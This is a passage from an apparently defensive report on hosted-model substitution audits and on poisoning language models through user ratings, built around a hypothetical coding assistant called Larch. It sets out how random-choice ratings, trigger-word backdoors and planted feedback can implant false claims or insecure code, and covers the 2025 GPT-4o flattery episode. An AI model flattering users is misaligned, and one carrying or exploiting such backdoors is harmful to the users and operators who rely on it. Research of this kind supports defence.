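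A failed test doesn't prove that a company swapped the model, because the company might have used different software or handled a setting incorrectly. Cai and colleagues compared several services with their own copies of two models, setting all of them to always choose the most likely next token. Across 100 prompts, the answers never matched exactly.

Auditors can check whether a service is running a closed model by comparing its answers with those from the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test to unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models, and found that one service's GPT-5 answers differed from OpenAI's. It also warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor tried.

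### Companies that swap only some requests

A dishonest company can make substitution harder to detect by doing it only occasionally. When Cai and colleagues mixed 20% of answers from a quantised model with 80% from the original, the MMD test detected the difference only about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. A company could also recognise common test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Larch's operator could make its tests harder to recognise by writing prompts that resemble its ordinary requests and spreading them over several days.

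Asking a model to identify itself doesn't help much, because a quantised copy has the same name as the original and a system prompt can tell a model to give a false name. Log probabilities, which show how likely each token was according to the model, provide stronger evidence. But many services don't provide them, and even the same model gives slightly different values on different hardware.

Honest companies also use different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that customers often can't see or control these settings. A test that treats every unusual setting as fraud will produce many false alarms.

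*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to solve both problems for models with public weights. It scores each answer by how surprising it is under the claimed model, measured in standard deviations from that model's typical output. Legitimate changes in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test uses the temperature that brings their average closest to zero. A substitute model tends to produce individual answers that still stand out after this adjustment, and the test counts those with scores above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, 200 answers from the claimed model would include about 0.3 of these on average. Real settings can produce more, so the auditor sets the limit by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

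When a main substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution 33% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and type of request. For each of the 26 services treated as honest, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. Adapted versions of the MMD test and the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detected no substitutions when they had to allow for the same range of settings. Gao and colleagues' 77.4% is therefore a poor guide to how often their test would catch a company that mixes models and hides its settings.

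The new method can also miss a model entirely. With longer answers and default settings, it detected an older Qwen model from one supplier 69% of the time, but never detected the same model from its developer's own platform, even with 400 requests.

Another recent audit doesn't reliably distinguish a swapped model from a changed setting. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of model swaps and only 8% of small temperature changes, but it also flagged 61% of changes in reasoning effort, which is how much a model works through a problem before answering. A customer might still want to know that the same model is running with less reasoning effort, since the reduction saves the provider money.

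### What each method would detect

| Change | Attestation that covers the weights | Model Equality Testing | *API-TAIL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model answers every request | Detects it if the customer knows the right hash | Usually detects it | Usually detects it |
| Another model answers one request in ten | Detects it if the customer encrypts every request to an attested server | Usually misses it | Often detects it |
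| A quantised copy | Detects it if the customer knows the right hash | Often detects it, but is weak on 16-bit copies | Accepts some quantisation as legitimate |
| A changed system prompt | Detects it only if the report also covers the prompt | May detect it | Accepts default system prompts as legitimate |
| A rare backdoor | Detects it only if someone added it after the customer learned the right hash | Almost always misses it | Almost always misses it |

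A customer who doesn't know a service's system prompt can't reproduce it in a reference model, but they can compare the service's new answers with saved ones, as ProbeID does for tools. A difference would show that something had changed, but the cause could be the prompt, the weights or a setting.

Statistical tests are worst at finding backdoors. If a trigger appears in one prompt in 100,000, a random set of 25 prompts has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of including it, and a set of 200 has about a 1 in 500 chance. Even if the trigger were included, one strange answer probably wouldn't make the service fail the test. Attestation would reveal a backdoor that the hosting company had added to an open model, but not one that was already in the published weights.

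## Poisoning a model through user feedback

A server can produce a valid attestation for weights that hostile users helped to train. Anyone with a Larch account can help train the next release by rating Larch's responses. But users can rate only what Larch writes, and it doesn't normally write the false statements or insecure code that an attacker would want to reward.

### Rewarding a random choice

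*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this obstacle. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true answer and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up for the false one or a thumbs-down for the true one. To the operator, this looks like a user with a preference. After the next round of training, the model is more likely to give the false answer to an ordinary question that doesn't ask for a random choice.

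In one experiment, the false answer described an invented African animal called a Wag. The attack worked better when the attacker ended each request with the question "What is a Wag?" Hillel and colleagues think the question helps because training then links the false answer to it as well as to the random choice.

The attack requires a model that will give the attacker's false answer, and most models will. GPT-5 gave it 43% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, gave it 47% of the time. Zephyr-7B-beta, another small model, included it in 68% of its answers, sometimes with extra text around it.

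### Why a 50% answer teaches most

The main experiments used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns directly from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without a reward model. KTO makes the answers that users liked more likely than they were before training, and the answers they disliked less likely, while discouraging the model from drifting too far overall. In symbols, training adjusts the weights to minimise the average, over all rated answers, of

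1 − σ(fβ(r − z))

where f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The term r is ln(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the model now gives this answer to this prompt and π₀ is the probability before training. The term z measures how far the model's answers to the prompt have drifted overall, and β, which was 0.1 in these experiments, sets how sharply the loss responds to changes. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.

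Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the attacker liked the false one. If training raises that answer's probability from 40% to 80%, then r is ln 2, or 0.69, z is 0.33, and the loss on that rating falls from 0.5 to about 0.491.

An attacker can't reward an answer that never appears, and a thumbs-up can't make an answer more likely if the model already gives it every time. In the two-answer example, if the false answer has probability p, the attacker sees it in a fraction p of attempts. At the start of training, each thumbs-up raises the model's internal score for that answer in proportion to 1 − p. The average effect of an attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so one attempt at 50% has about the same effect as 25 at either extreme. Giving a thumbs-down to the true answer has the same average effect, so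 an attacker who does both doubles the average effect of each attempt.

### What the attack achieved

Hillel and colleagues simulated the attacker's ratings and mixed them with ordinary preference data from a public collection. In the standard test, they trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with about 7 billion weights, on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. To produce the poisoned examples, an attacker would need about 200 short conversations, which one person could hold in a few days.

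Before training, the model chose the false statement about the invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. An attacker with only a prompt box and two rating buttons raised this to 51%, or to 65% by adding the ordinary question. An attacker who could write the training examples directly reached 97%. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, so an operator relying on such benchmarks would not have noticed the attack.

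The attack also worked with false financial news, such as a report of a sudden 9% fall in the S&P 500. The model chose the false headlines 34% of the time before the attack and 81% afterwards. With only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, it chose the false headlines 73% of the time.

The result on insecure code matters most for Larch. The attacker rewarded programs that fetch data from a website without checking that the site is genuine, which lets someone on the same network intercept the traffic. After training, the model chose the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice questions and wrote it in 60% of answers to open-ended requests.

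### Where it fell short

A multiple-choice question shows the model the false claim, but chatbot users usually ask open questions. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions, the invented facts and false news mostly disappeared from the answers. With training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10% to 40% of them poisoned, the model gave the answers it would have given before the poisoning. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, false claims appeared in 16% of open-ended answers. An attacker is much less likely to be able to supply 5,000 ratings that make up half of the operator's training data than to supply 200 ratings.

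They suggest that the code attack worked better because the model had already learned the insecure pattern and the attack only had to make it more likely, whereas inserting an invented fact requires overriding what the model has learned. That explanation fits the results, but the results come from a few examples of each kind.

The attack was also much weaker under direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other.

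| Target and training method | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, KTO | 65%, up from 5% | Original answers returned |
| False financial news, KTO | 81%, up from 34% | Original answers returned |
| Insecure code, KTO | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal, DPO | 11% | 5% |

The change under DPO is a small fraction of the change under KTO, so it is hard to accept Hillel and colleagues' description of the two effects as comparable. This holds whether the 11% they report for DPO is the new rate or the increase over the original model, which their wording leaves unclear. The choice of training method seems to matter a great deal, and they tested only two.

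The experiments show that one ordinary user's ratings can change a model's weights so that it gives a false or insecure answer, but not that anyone could do this to ChatGPT or Claude. The study did not attack a commercial system, and it used GPT-5 only to show that a leading model would agree to choose at random. A company may also filter its ratings, combine them with other signals or train a reward model on them first, as OpenAI does. The experiments included none of these steps.

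### Attacks through the reward model

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) reports that a reward model gives some protection against poisoned feedback. In the attack it studies, a paid annotator adds a secret word to some prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. The annotator's aim is to make the model obey any harmful request containing that word.

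Poisoning only 0.5% of the labels, or 212 conversations, was enough to corrupt a reward model with 7 billion weights. On prompts with the secret word, it picked the harmless answer 43% of the time, down from 73%, while its accuracy on other prompts did not fall. But a chat model trained with the poisoned reward model stayed safe until the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the labels, which Rando and Tramèr considered likely to be impractical. The attacker could mislabel the answers used to train the reward model, but could not control the answers that the chat model later gave it to score.

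That study used Llama 2 models, which are now old, and an even older dataset. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues ran similar tests on newer models with up to 8 billion weights. They also considered an attacker who poisons the earlier fine-tuning stage, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 2% of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, or 90 examples. The model then obeyed more than 90% of harmful requests containing a trigger phrase, but clean preference training brought that rate close to zero. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's labels had almost no effect when the fine-tuning data was clean. When they combined the two attacks, the backdoor survived in all but the smallest model. Clean preference training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it,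 and poisoned preference training revived it.

This may explain part of the earlier result. In their main experiments, Rando and Tramèr also used the poisoned conversations for fine-tuning, so their 5% attack targeted two stages. They report that the attack also works with clean fine-tuning data, which doesn't fit well with the newer finding.

DPO trains the model directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, and was easier to attack. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, poisoning 2% of the preference pairs was enough for the trigger to work every time, even with clean fine-tuning data. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22) halved the share of preference pairs the attacker needed to poison. This is compatible with the weak DPO result in *LLM Hypnosis*, because Sanderson and colleagues' attacker could rewrite stored training data and needed only to create a response to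 a trigger, while Hillel's had to change the answer to an ordinary question.

Larch is exposed at both stages because its operator fine-tunes it on users' conversations and then trains it on their ratings. If the operator tested each stage with clean data in the other, both could look safe. The operator needs to test the final model with poisoned data in both stages. Sanderson and colleagues also point out that this attacker can't poison a training stage that doesn't use human preference labels. If the operator scored Larch's code only by whether it passed automated tests, a dishonest thumbs-up would have no effect at that stage.

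### Whether the count or the share matters

Hillel's 100 poisoned examples made up about 1% of the training data. If Larch's operator collected five million ratings, 100 poisoned ratings would be 0.002%. Whether the attack would still work depends on whether it requires a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the training data.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) provides the best evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted documents in the training data meant to teach each model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The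 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples were needed. Hillel and colleagues also found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

This finding may not apply directly to ratings, because Souly and colleagues let the attacker write the poisoned text and their backdoors needed a trigger. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of them doesn't teach the model to ignore it. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors from the first experiment would survive later safety training, and in a related test, further clean training gradually weakened the backdoors.

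Rando and Tramèr concluded the opposite, that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. Training the chat model for two passes on data with 3% poisoned exposed it to more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. But training twice on the same prompts is not the same as training once on twice as many different prompts, so the test doesn't settle the question.

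Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, offer a formula that helps to reconcile the two sides. Their attacker can read the operator's stored preference data and flip some of the labels, as an insider or intruder could. For a simplified kind of model trained with DPO, they prove that an exact attack needs at least

‖g‖/(2β)

flips. To understand g, imagine that the model already behaves exactly as the attacker wants. Training on the honest data would then pull it back towards its normal behaviour, and ‖g‖ is the strength of that pull. One flip can cancel at most 2β of it. With β at 0.1 and a pull of 2, the attacker needs at least 10 flips.

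If the operator collects twice as many honest ratings on the subject the attacker is targeting, the pull of those ratings roughly doubles, and so does the minimum number of ratings the attacker must flip. The attack then depends on the share of ratings that are poisoned. Honest ratings on unrelated subjects add little to the pull, so the operator could collect millions more of them without making the attack much harder. In that case, the attack depends on the number of poisoned ratings rather than their share of the total. Suppose 200 of Larch's five million ratings are poisoned and all 200 concern one obscure software library. If only 300 honest ratings mention that library, the attacker controls 40% of the ratings about it.

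The experiments fit this account fairly well. Hillel's clean data came from a general collection that would have contained nothing about wags and probably little about the invented headlines. Rando and Tramèr found that an attack confined to prompts about murder worked with 3% of the data poisoned instead of 5%. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds new preference pairs, instead of flipping old ones, needs a number proportional to the size of the original dataset.

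Honest ratings protect a topic from poisoning only if the users giving them can recognise a bad answer. Many people would give a thumbs-down to a false claim that the stock market had crashed, but a programmer may give a thumbs-up to a program that skips a security check, because it still runs and they didn't read it closely. Larch could therefore have thousands of honest ratings on network code and still have little protection against the insecure pattern.

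Yang and colleagues' theory is stronger than their tests. In trials on real preference data, they recovered attacks that flipped 7 of 50 labels and 10 of 401, but they had constructed each target so that a successful set of flips existed. After the 7 flips, the retrained model was about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the attacker's target. They also derive conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO designed to withstand a limited number of flips.

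### Coding assistants that learn from edits

Users of a coding assistant give implicit feedback when they accept, reject or correct a suggestion. If the assistant trains on corrections, its users can write the answers it learns from as well as judge them. An attacker can then replace a safe suggestion with an unsafe one, without needing the random-choice trick.

*FDI* (Sun, Du et al., 2024) identifies seven parts of coding assistants that learn from feedback, only one of which is the model.

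| Part of the assistant | How it can use feedback | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Example retriever | Adds users' corrected code to later prompts | Plant instructions that the model follows for other users |
| Cache | Reuses answers to earlier requests | Plant a malicious answer directly |
| Model | Trains on corrected code | Plant a backdoor |
| Output filter | Learns which insecure suggestions to block | Teach it to let certain code through |
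| Ranker | Learns which suggestions users accept | Move certain code to the top of the list |

Attacks on the retriever and the cache don't require training, so they can take effect as soon as the assistant stores the attacker's contribution. Testing new weights before release would not catch them.

Sun and colleagues tried two of these attacks on systems they built themselves. The first system was a copy of Jigsaw, a research system that retrieves examples from past feedback, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Planted examples made it suggest links to malicious sites and code that runs commands from a remote computer. The second was an extended version of FauxPilot, an open-source code completion tool, that kept training on users' feedback. A small number of planted samples gave it backdoors that made it produce vulnerable code, advertisements and malicious libraries. The existing defences they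 examined didn't work.

The researchers didn't attack a commercial assistant. They list GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Amazon CodeWhisperer among the assistants that collect feedback, but these products don't necessarily use it in a way the attacks could exploit. The models they tested were also much weaker than today's. Poisoning through feedback has become more realistic in one respect, because Cursor now trains its Composer model on user interactions every few hours.

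Frequent updates also help an attacker learn which samples work. Sun and colleagues describe how an attacker could submit several groups of samples, each designed to pass a different filter, and check after the next update which groups had an effect. An attacker could run this experiment about five times a day on a model updated every five hours, compared with twice a year on a model updated twice a year.

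### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented case of user ratings changing a widely used model involved no attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI regarded this as a safety problem as well as an annoyance, because many people had started asking ChatGPT for very personal advice.

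By Sunday the early results clearly showed that something was wrong, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the old model. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, published on 2 May, identified the new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and described changes to memory and to how recent the model's information was. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI thought that together they might have caused the model's flattery. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations make flattery worse in some cases.

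OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers felt uneasy about the model's tone and style, but didn't identify the problem as flattery. OpenAI released the update despite their unease, and later called that decision wrong.

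OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B tests look good. It added tests for flattery, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

Neither account shows how much each change contributed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from ratings. OpenAI says only that user feedback probably amplified it. The episode is still strong evidence that ratings can help push a model in a direction its developer doesn't want, and that the result can pass review and reach hundreds of millions of people.

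This incident is weaker evidence that an attacker could do the same. The ratings came from a huge number of sincere users, and they had this effect only after OpenAI gave them more influence. Flattery can appear in almost any conversation, so an attacker trying to change how flattering ChatGPT is would have to compete with everyone else's ratings. Such a broad change is also easy to notice, and this one lasted only a few days.

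An attacker with a narrow aim would need far fewer ratings and would attract less attention. If Larch started recommending an insecure setting for one obscure library, its average approval rating wouldn't change, expert testers would probably never ask about that library, and a test for flattery wouldn't detect the problem. The operator would have a better chance of stopping such an attack before training by limiting how much any one account can contribute.

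## Limiting how far one contributor can shift a model

A user's rating of Larch passes through several stages before it changes the weights, and the operator can add a defence at each. A dishonest rating is easiest to stop at the start, before anyone has trained on it.

### Account checks

If anyone could rate Larch's answers without logging in, one person with a script could submit thousands of ratings. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) works out what a similar attack would cost on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by asking visitors to vote between two anonymous answers. Apart from the one-time cost of preparing the attack, the cost is

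⌈N/m⌉ × a + N × c

where N is the number of votes the attacker needs, m is the number each account may cast, a is the price of an account and c is the cost of casting one vote. The brackets mean rounding up. Requiring a login raises a, limiting each account's votes lowers m, and making voters solve a puzzle that is hard to automate raises c.

Suppose an attack on Larch needs 100 ratings, the number that worked in one of Hillel's tests, and the operator counts at most five per account. The attacker then needs 20 accounts. Many sites check new accounts by texting a code to a phone number, but vendors openly sell ways around this. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* puts the average price per account, in the year to July 2025, at $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, so 20 accounts would cost $5.20 with American numbers or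 about $99 with Japanese ones. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked only 21% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who paid for every failed attempt would still spend only about $25 on 20 American accounts.

A limit on ratings per account therefore depends on the operator's defences against fake accounts. Larch's operator could count ratings only from people who had paid for three months. At $20 a month, 20 accounts would cost $1,200 for that long, which might put off a prankster but not a rival company or a government. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The companies weren't trying to poison Claude, but 24,000 accounts could submit 120,000 ratings at five each.

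### Caps on each person's influence

A cap should limit each person to a fixed number of ratings rather than a percentage of the data, because Hillel and colleagues found that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. If Larch's operator collects five million ratings and caps each account at 0.01% of them, one account can still submit 500.

A low cap also discards useful data. A programmer who rates 200 answers a month probably knows Larch well, but a cap of five would throw away 195 of those ratings. The operator could instead keep all 200 and give each a fortieth of the normal weight, so together they count as five.

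*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* also suggests giving less weight to prompts that someone has used before. This would limit an attacker who pasted the same request 100 times. But when Hillel and colleagues used several wordings of their request for a random choice, the attack worked at least as well as with a single wording.

### Removing unusual ratings

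Operators can also look for accounts whose ratings don't resemble other people's. The Chatbot Arena study calculates how likely each voter's record would be if the voter were honest, and flags the voter if fewer than 1% of simulated honest records are at least as unlikely.

In simulations, this caught attackers who voted at random whenever the model they wanted to promote wasn't one of the two on screen, but it missed attackers who followed the site's public rankings in those votes. Making the public rankings slightly wrong exposed the attackers who copied them, also in simulation, but would make the rankings less useful to everyone else.

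Larch has no public ranking to copy, but an attacker could hide by rating ordinary answers honestly. If four of every five ratings were honest, the attack would need 100 accounts instead of 20, and American phone checks for all 100 would cost $26.

Caps make this kind of detection harder because they leave less evidence about each account. If honest users give a thumbs-up 80% of the time, about a third of them will give five in a row by chance. A test with a 1% false alarm rate would flag 10,000 of every million honest users. The operator might do better by looking for groups, such as 20 accounts opened in the same week that all rated answers about one obscure library. But an attacker can open the accounts months apart, and a company that has just adopted the library might innocently produce the same pattern.

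Filtering individual votes has limits too. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested a filter based on how often each model normally beats the other, and the strongest attacks still raised a model by more than six places. An attacker who can alter the operator's stored data can shift a model even more easily. *SAFER* (2025) cites an attack that got past conventional defences after flipping only 0.3% of preference labels.

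### Training that tolerates some bad ratings

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes a method called Trim-K. For each pair of answers, Trim-K calculates how much the training signal would change if someone swapped the preferred and rejected answers. It then deletes the K pairs with the largest effect, without trying to work out which labels are dishonest. An attacker can't disguise a pair by flipping its label, because the size of the effect is the same in both directions.

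Suppose there are 1,000 pairs and the attacker can flip 100. The 100 most influential pairs have an average effect of 1.5, and no other pair has an effect above 0.5. Without a defence, flipping the top 100 could shift the average training signal by as much as 100 × 1.5/1,000, or 0.15. Trimming those 100 pairs limits the shift to 100 × 0.5/900, or about 0.06.

However, deleting 100 mostly honest pairs also shifts the signal, by up to 0.2 in this example according to the method's formula. The total, 0.26, is larger than the 0.15 that the attacker could have caused with no defence. On any dataset, the formula gives a total at least as large as the undefended worst case. The real shift from deleting honest data may be much smaller, so the case for trimming depends on experiments.

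Those experiments used 160,000 training pairs, with 30% of the labels flipped. When the attacker flipped the most influential pairs, trimming reduced the measured distance between the poisoned model and an unpoisoned one from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attacker aiming for a particular result, the best version was only 9.3% better than a simpler method that keeps the weights close to their starting point. With smaller attacks, the defence could do more harm than the attack. An attack on Larch with 100 dishonest ratings among millions would be far smaller than any of these.

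The operator also has to guess K. If the guess is too low, the guarantee doesn't hold, and if it's too high, the operator discards good data. The proof covers only a simplified kind of model and only an attacker who flips existing labels, whereas Larch's users add new ratings.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the result of training can depend on any one person's data. Typically, the training program restricts how far each person's data can move the weights and then adds random noise. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) showed that this technique, designed to protect privacy, also limits poisoning.

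Under user-level differential privacy, changing all of one user's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and the operator chooses ε. The limit for k colluding users can be found by replacing their honest data with poisoned data one user at a time. Each replacement multiplies the probability by at most e^ε, so all k together multiply it by at most e^(kε).

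| Colluding users | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 485 million |
| 100 | 2.7 | 22,000 | More than 10^43 |

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the next version of Larch would recommend a certain insecure setting without any attack. With ε at 0.1, 20 colluding users could raise this to at most 7.4%. For 100 users, the calculated limit is far above 100%, so it offers no protection, though their attack could still fail.

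The guarantee holds whatever the attackers write, and the operator doesn't have to identify them. But each "user" is really an account, so an attacker can buy more accounts. Frequent releases also weaken the guarantee, because the values of ε add up when the same people contribute to more than one. Ten releases at 0.1 give a total of 1, which is almost useless against 20 users. Lowering ε requires more noise, which does the most damage to subjects with few honest ratings.

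Practical systems often use a weaker form of differential privacy with a small allowance, δ, for exceptions. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) shows that the allowance adds δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) to the limit for k users. With δ at 0.00001 and ε at 0.1, the limit for 20 users rises by only 0.06 percentage points.

Ma and colleagues also designed attacks, which did less damage than the theory allows. Either differential privacy protects better than the proofs guarantee, or stronger attacks are possible. Their experiments used much simpler models than the one behind a coding assistant, so they are weak evidence about Larch.

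### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting users' data. A server sends the current model to selected devices. Each device trains it on local data and returns only the changes to the weights, which the server averages. Larch could learn from programmers' corrections this way without seeing their source code. However, the operator would need a model small enough to run on users' computers and could no longer keep its weights secret.

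This gives an attacker more freedom than a rating button does. A modified copy of Larch can return any changes, including ones that genuine training would never produce. Suppose five devices propose changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 10 to the same weight. The average is 2.16, and almost all of that comes from the last device.

Robust averaging reduces this influence. The median of the five changes is 0.2, and a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, is about 0.23. Another method, Krum, selects one device's full set of changes, choosing the set closest to its neighbours. All three assume that most devices are honest and that honest devices return similar changes.

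Assuming that honest contributions are similar is risky when users do different kinds of work. *ByzFL* (2025) warns that robust methods can mistake honest but unusual contributions for attacks and discard them. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that some of these defences perform worse when users' data differ. For example, contributions from the few programmers who use Larch for an old banking language might look like attacks. An attacker could also avoid detection by staying within the normal range and shifting the model slightly in every round. *ByzFL* describes one remedy, which is to make the contributions less variable before comparing them.

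### Hiding contributions or inspecting them

Changes to the weights can reveal information about the data that produced them. Secure aggregation, as *CQSA* (2026) describes it, prevents this by letting the server learn only the total of the devices' changes. In a simple version, two devices agree on a secret number, say 7. One adds it to its change of 0.2 and sends 7.2. The other subtracts it from its change of 0.3 and sends −6.7. The server adds the two messages and gets the correct total, 0.5, without learning either change.

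If the second device were malicious and wanted to contribute 10, it would send 3, which looks no more suspicious than −6.7. The server can't take a median or discard an outlier because it never sees the individual changes. *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) identifies the same conflict. Robust averaging needs each device's contribution, or at least statistics about it, but secure aggregation is designed to hide this information.

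Some schemes let the server measure the distances between contributions without reading them. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) points out that these distances leak information. Such schemes often have to convert the contributions to whole numbers within a fixed range. According to *FORTA* (2025), a small range risks errors and a large one requires more computation. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) surveys other approaches, including trusted hardware, splitting each contribution among several servers, and encryption that allows calculations on hidden data. This encryption does not protect privacy if the server doing the calculations also holds the key.

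A cruder compromise is to hide each device's contribution within a group of ten and compare the group totals. With 1,000 devices divided into 100 groups, 50 attackers in different groups could corrupt half the totals, which is enough to defeat a median. If the server could compare individual devices, it would take 500 attackers to do the same. An operator worried mainly about poisoning should therefore be wary of federated learning with secure aggregation.

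### Testing the retrained model

General benchmarks are almost useless for finding a planted claim, so the operator needs tests aimed at the claims an attacker might want to plant. Testers should use both multiple-choice questions, which can reveal a false claim that rarely appears in open-ended answers, and open-ended questions, which are what users mostly ask. They should also scan generated code for insecure patterns. An AI model can do much of the marking. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-4o, whose marks matched human judgement on every answer they checked.

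These tests work only if the operator guesses what an attacker might plant. The ratings can help with that guess, because an attacker will usually have to rate answers related to the target. The operator can list the subjects that recently gained the most ratings from new accounts and compare the old and new models on those. It could also train a second model without the newest accounts' ratings and look for differences, though this would roughly double the cost of training.

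An attacker can respond by using older accounts or working slowly. If insecure suggestions become two percentage points more common with each release, comparing each release only with the previous one may miss the change, but after ten releases the increase is 20 points. The operator should therefore also compare each release with a fixed baseline version from several months earlier.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

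European law will require some operators to address these problems. The European Commission's *Article 15* covers only high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary coding assistant like Larch.

Paragraph 4 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, which the law calls feedback loops. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the technical problem as a model's outputs changing the data it later receives. A high-risk system that learned to flatter users because they rewarded flattery could fall under this paragraph even if no attacker was involved.

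Paragraph 5 requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. It doesn't set a limit on each user's influence or require any particular defence. Dishonest ratings should count as data poisoning, even when they come from customers who are allowed to submit ratings. The paragraph opens by describing attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which leaves some doubt about such customers, but its sentence on data poisoning has no such restriction.

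These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An operator that retrains a high-risk system every few hours will need to know whether learning from new ratings counts as a significant design change.

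### Training without user ratings

The surest way to stop users' ratings from poisoning a model is not to train on them. The operator can instead train on ratings from paid reviewers, scores from automated tests of code, or both. It can still read users' ratings to find faults.

Paid reviewers are easier to identify and hold to a contract, though one of them could still be dishonest, as in Rando and Tramèr's attack. Their preferences may also differ from those of ordinary users. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes this trade-off, citing a study in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged generated text very differently from schoolteachers. A program that skips a security check can still pass every automated test of whether it works, so Larch's operator would need security tests as well.

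The operator could also use user ratings to choose which conversations the reviewers see, and train only on the reviewers' labels. An attacker with 20 accounts could then waste the reviewers' time and draw their attention to certain subjects, but would have to fool them to get a false answer rewarded. Reviewing 1% of five million rated conversations would mean reading 50,000, which is expensive but possible for a monthly release. Reviewers couldn't keep up with a release every five hours, so an operator that wants to learn from users that quickly has to accept more risk of poisoning.

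## Logs as an attack route and as a leak

Larch's operator collects its users' conversations and error logs, even if it never trains on their data. An outsider can plant text in those logs that misleads the person or agent reading them. An intruder who copies the logs may find users' source code and passwords.

### How an error message becomes an instruction

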